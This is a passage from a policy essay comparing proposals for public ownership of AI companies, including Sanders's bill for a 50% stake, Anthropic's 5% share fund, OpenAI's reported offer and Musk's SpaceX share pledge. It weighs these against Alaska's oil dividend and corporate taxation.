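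In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware.

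Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, and the board could choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion. At $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, worth $105 billion, so the fund would more than double in value while the company grew by half.

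The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive money from it. In Paine's terms, the fund would be charity rather than a right, because no one outside the company could demand a payment.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. The next day he promised one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*). In late November he raised the pledge to two shares, one of them from the company. *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (Reuters, 2026) put the gift at about $18 billion, assuming all 72 million children receive both shares.

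That assumption may be too generous. SpaceX promised its share to every "currently active" Trump Account, a government-created investment account for someone under 18. A child whose parents had not opened one could therefore miss out. The company will also issue new shares for this purpose, which will slightly reduce the part of the company that each existing share represents, so all SpaceX's stockholders will bear part of the cost.

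### Who says the public is owed a share

Of these proposals, only Sanders's clearly rests on the claim that AI is built on everyone's knowledge. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he calls accumulated human knowledge a public resource "far more valuable than oil" and says that the companies have essentially stolen people's creative work. He also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that models learned from humanity's "collective experience" and "knowledge".

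Altman's remark accurately describes a training corpus, but depending on collective knowledge does not by itself create a debt. The comparison with oil also leaves out Alaska's power to refuse drilling, which let the state charge the royalty that made its dividend possible. Nobody held a similar right over the whole training corpus, although individual authors held rights over parts of it.

The other proposals are mostly based on what AI may do to people in the future. Anthropic gives the risk to workers as one reason its fund may need to try bolder measures. OpenAI wants people who own no stocks to share in the growth that AI brings. Musk gave no reason for his gift when he announced it, though he has said elsewhere that government cheques are the best response to unemployment caused by AI.

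President Trump gave a more political reason for public stakes. If Americans benefit from AI's success, he said, "they're gonna like it better" (quoted in Axios' *Trump*, 2026). Sanders's bill seems to have some appeal across party lines. According to Ma (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposed it but acknowledged that the idea resonated with people, including conservatives.

These reasons justify different payments. Concern about lost jobs, like Paine's argument about harm, supports paying mainly the people harmed. An equal payment to everyone fits the idea that everyone jointly owns the source, and that idea creates a problem for Sanders's bill.

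### Humanity's knowledge and America's dividend

Sanders writes that because AI is built on the knowledge of humanity, its wealth "must benefit humanity". But his bill would pay Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population (about 340 million of roughly 8.2 billion people).

A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. The table compares this with the same payout on 5% of Anthropic, which listed its shares in November. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Fortune reported that the share price had risen further by 4 December, to about 45% above the offer price. That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

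| Public stake | Value of the stake | 5% yearly payout | Per American | Per person on Earth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of the largest US AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $43 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $108 billion | $5.4 billion | $16 | $0.66 |

Anthropic has not promised to pay out 5% a year, or to pay everyone. If it sold the whole stake at this price and divided the money equally, each American would receive a single payment of about $320, or each person in the world would receive about $13. A fund of this size could help a smaller group a great deal, since the $5.4 billion would give 540,000 displaced workers $10,000 each.

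Even the $1,030 may be too high. Sanders's bill would send the payout to the Treasury for direct payments "and other measures" to raise living standards, and he hopes it will eventually help pay for health care, education and housing. Alaska's experience suggests that this spending would compete with the cheques for money. If Congress, like Alaska, put about a sixth of the money towards the dividend, each American would get about $170.

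A sum of $43 is small, but it is at least two weeks' income for the many people who live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. If all of humanity owns the source in equal shares, everyone should receive an equal payment, which would send 96% of the money outside the United States, though no American politician is likely to propose that.

Even if Americans wrote half of the corpus and each country received money in proportion to what its people wrote, half of the fund would still be owed to foreigners. Americans would get about $515 each and everyone else about $22. This division would also abandon the idea of equal ownership, since an American who has written nothing would receive far more than a Kenyan who has spent ten years editing Wikipedia.

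Alaska can exclude Texans from its dividend because the oil lies under land that belongs to Alaska. The United States could not exclude foreign authors from a dividend on AI companies for the same reason, because the training data includes their work, such as Māori broadcasts, German song lyrics and Indian newspapers.

Better arguments for a national dividend are that the US government can tax American companies, answers to American voters, and will have to support Americans who lose their jobs. Governments routinely tax local companies to benefit their own citizens, without any theory about who contributed to the companies' success. Other governments could do the same by taxing AI services sold in their countries. So Congress could reasonably pay the dividend to Americans alone, but Sanders could not then present it as the return of humanity's property, because it would be an ordinary use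 of the power to tax.

Private gifts do not solve this problem either. Musk limited his to American children. Anthropic's fund could give money abroad, since its announcement mentions only donations to non-profits and payments to "specific populations", but the company would choose which populations.

### A share of income and a share of control

Stock usually gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company already does this. An independent trust holds a class of shares that let it elect a majority of the board but give it no right to profits. The founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, also with no right to profits. Some of Anthropic's business partners hold shares that earn profits but have no vote.

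A public fund that received half of the shares that earn profits would be entitled to half of the income, but it would have less than a quarter of the votes on most matters and no part in choosing the majority of the board. Sanders's bill asks for half of all the equity "in exact proportion", which seems to mean half of every class of shares, though it is unclear how the Treasury would take half of the founders' one share.

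Sanders wants the public to have control as well as income. In his essay, he proposed giving the government as many board seats as the other owners. Under the bill, the seven commissioners would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, with seats for experts in AI safety, privacy and managing large funds, among others.

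With exactly half of the votes, the commissioners could block anything that needs a majority but could not pass anything alone. They would also lose votes over time if they had to sell shares to pay the fund's dividend. If every company in the fund reinvested all its profits and paid its owners no cash, the commissioners would have to sell one share in 20 each year to pay out 5% of the fund's value, whatever the share price. After ten years, a 50% stake would have shrunk to about 30%, or to about 33% if the companies paid dividends of 1% a year.

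The commissioners could avoid selling by pressing the companies to pay larger dividends, but the companies could not then spend that money on research or safety work. Alaska does not have this conflict, because its fund invests the oil money in many industries around the world and does not try to run the oil companies. Spreading the investments also protects the dividend if one industry does badly. OpenAI's proposed fund would be more like Alaska's in this respect than Sanders's would.

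The argument from collective knowledge supports a share of income much better than a share of control. Someone who explained a Python error on a forum in 2015 may deserve a little of the profit, but writing that explanation gave them no special insight into whether a new model is safe to release. The case for public control rests on the danger AI poses. People who live near a chemical plant have good reason to want a say in how it operates, even if they contributed nothing to it and own no shares in it. Governments normally give them that say through safety laws.

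Communities such as Te Hiku Media are an exception, because they claim control over particular recordings that they made and still look after. A seat on a federal commission would not give them that control. Two SpaceX shares would likewise give a child no real influence over the company, since Musk alone owns billions.

### Would it be a taking?

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Sanders's bill calls the transfer a tax, and courts do not usually treat taxes as takings. But the bill would take half of what the owners hold, in stock rather than money. The Constitution also requires direct taxes, which generally include taxes on owning property, to be divided among the states by population. Dividing a tax on AI stock this way would be very difficult, which may explain why the bill calls it an excise tax, a kind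 exempt from this requirement. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) says a congressional report warned in August of possible constitutional challenges.

Most of the people who would pay Sanders's tax did not take anyone's work, so it would be a poor answer to tell them that the companies took it first. A pension fund that bought AI shares last year, for example, paid the full market price and did not copy any books. Sanders points out that public pension funds hold hundreds of billions of dollars in company stock, as evidence that public ownership is normal. His tax would take half of any AI shares those funds hold, so some teachers and firefighters would pay for part of their own dividend.

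Paine proposed collecting his tax only when an owner died, which would have avoided much of this unfairness. Alaska avoided it by setting the royalty before the companies invested. Congress could copy Alaska more closely by announcing that companies founded after a certain date would owe the public a modest stake, though that would exempt the companies already worth trillions.

The voluntary proposals take nothing from anyone without consent. A company that gives away 5% of its stock still reduces its other owners' stakes, which is one reason to ask for stockholder approval.

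### Could the companies leave?

An oil company could not escape Alaska's royalty on Prudhoe Bay oil by moving to Canada, because the oil field is in Alaska. An AI company could move its headquarters there and copy the public web just as easily. Sanders's bill is meant to prevent such moves by taxing a company that moves abroad if its managers remain in the United States or most of its shareholders stay the same.

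These rules would probably stop a large company from leaving on paper, but they would have less effect on companies that do not exist yet. Suppose investors could put $10 million into an AI start-up with a one-in-ten chance of being worth $150 million to them. On average they would get back $15 million, so the risk would be worth taking. If they had to give up half of the $150 million but still bore all of the losses, the average would fall to $7.5 million, and they would keep their money or back a start-up in another country.

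The threshold also creates a sudden jump in what a company owes. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $200 million it would owe half its stock. If the company were worth $4 billion, one more sale could cost its owners $2 billion. A rate that rose gradually with the company's size would remove this jump, and a lower rate would leave more reason to invest. At 5%, the investors in the example would still expect more than $14 million.

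### A regulator that owns what it regulates

A government with a stake in AI companies would earn less if it stopped them from selling a dangerous model. If blocking a release reduced the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion on paper, or about $2,000 for each American. The next year's dividend would fall by about $100 a person. Officials might still block the release, but they would have to explain the smaller cheques to voters, and Alaskans have shown how much voters can care about a dividend.

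OpenAI's reported offer raised this concern. At the time, the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

Defenders of public ownership can point out that the federal government already has a financial interest in companies' success, because it takes 21% of their taxable profit. Few people think this makes it unfit to regulate food or aircraft. That is a fair reply if the public stake is small and carries no votes. It is weaker if the stake is half the company, and weaker still if the same officials manage the fund and decide which models are safe. Sanders's commissioners would have to promote both public safety and "financial solvency", and the bill's summary does not say which takes priority.

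### When share prices fall

The value of pledged shares can change a great deal before they are transferred. On the Friday before Musk's first pledge, a SpaceX share closed at $146.03. Reuters's late-November valuation of $18 billion implies a price of about $125, 14% lower. Each child's two shares were then worth about $250. The price could change again before Musk can transfer his shares, because a temporary ban on selling them lasts until June 2027.

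Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if they lost value. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If their price fell by 40%, a 5% payout would drop from about $1,030 for each American to about $620. That would be a loss to people who had come to rely on the money and to any health or housing programme it funded. Basing the payout on the fund's average value over five years, as Alaska does, would slow the fall.

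The risk would be greater if the government bought its shares. Fortune (2026) warned in June that enthusiasm for public stakes might lead the government to invest huge sums of taxpayers' money in unprofitable companies. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it acquired in August 2025, had gained almost 400% by the following July. But one successful investment during a boom in chip stocks is weak evidence of how stakes in AI companies would perform.

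### Why not just tax them?

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to the reported OpenAI stake with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Purely as sources of public income, a stake and a tax on profits can be nearly the same. A company that makes $100 in profit pays $21 in federal tax and has $79 left for its owners. A public fund with 5% of the stock would be entitled to $3.95 of that. Congress could raise the same amount by increasing the tax rate from 21% to about 25%, without creating a fund or arguing over the fund's voting rights. To match a 50% stake, the rate would have to be about 60%.

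A tax would also be easier to aim at economic rent. Congress could let AI companies deduct all their investment, plus a normal return on it, and charge a higher rate on the remaining profit. A public stake takes the same fraction of all profit, including the return investors needed before they would pay for the chips.

An important advantage of stock over a profits tax is that a public fund can sell shares before the company makes a profit. An AI company may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and still make a loss, because investors expect large profits later. A profits tax would raise nothing from it in the meantime. The fund would also keep its claim on the later profits if a future Congress cut the tax rate just as they arrived, though Congress could also sell the shares. Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to protect their fund's principal from politicians, but the amendment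 did not protect the dividend.

Sanders's bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and he would then have to introduce it again.
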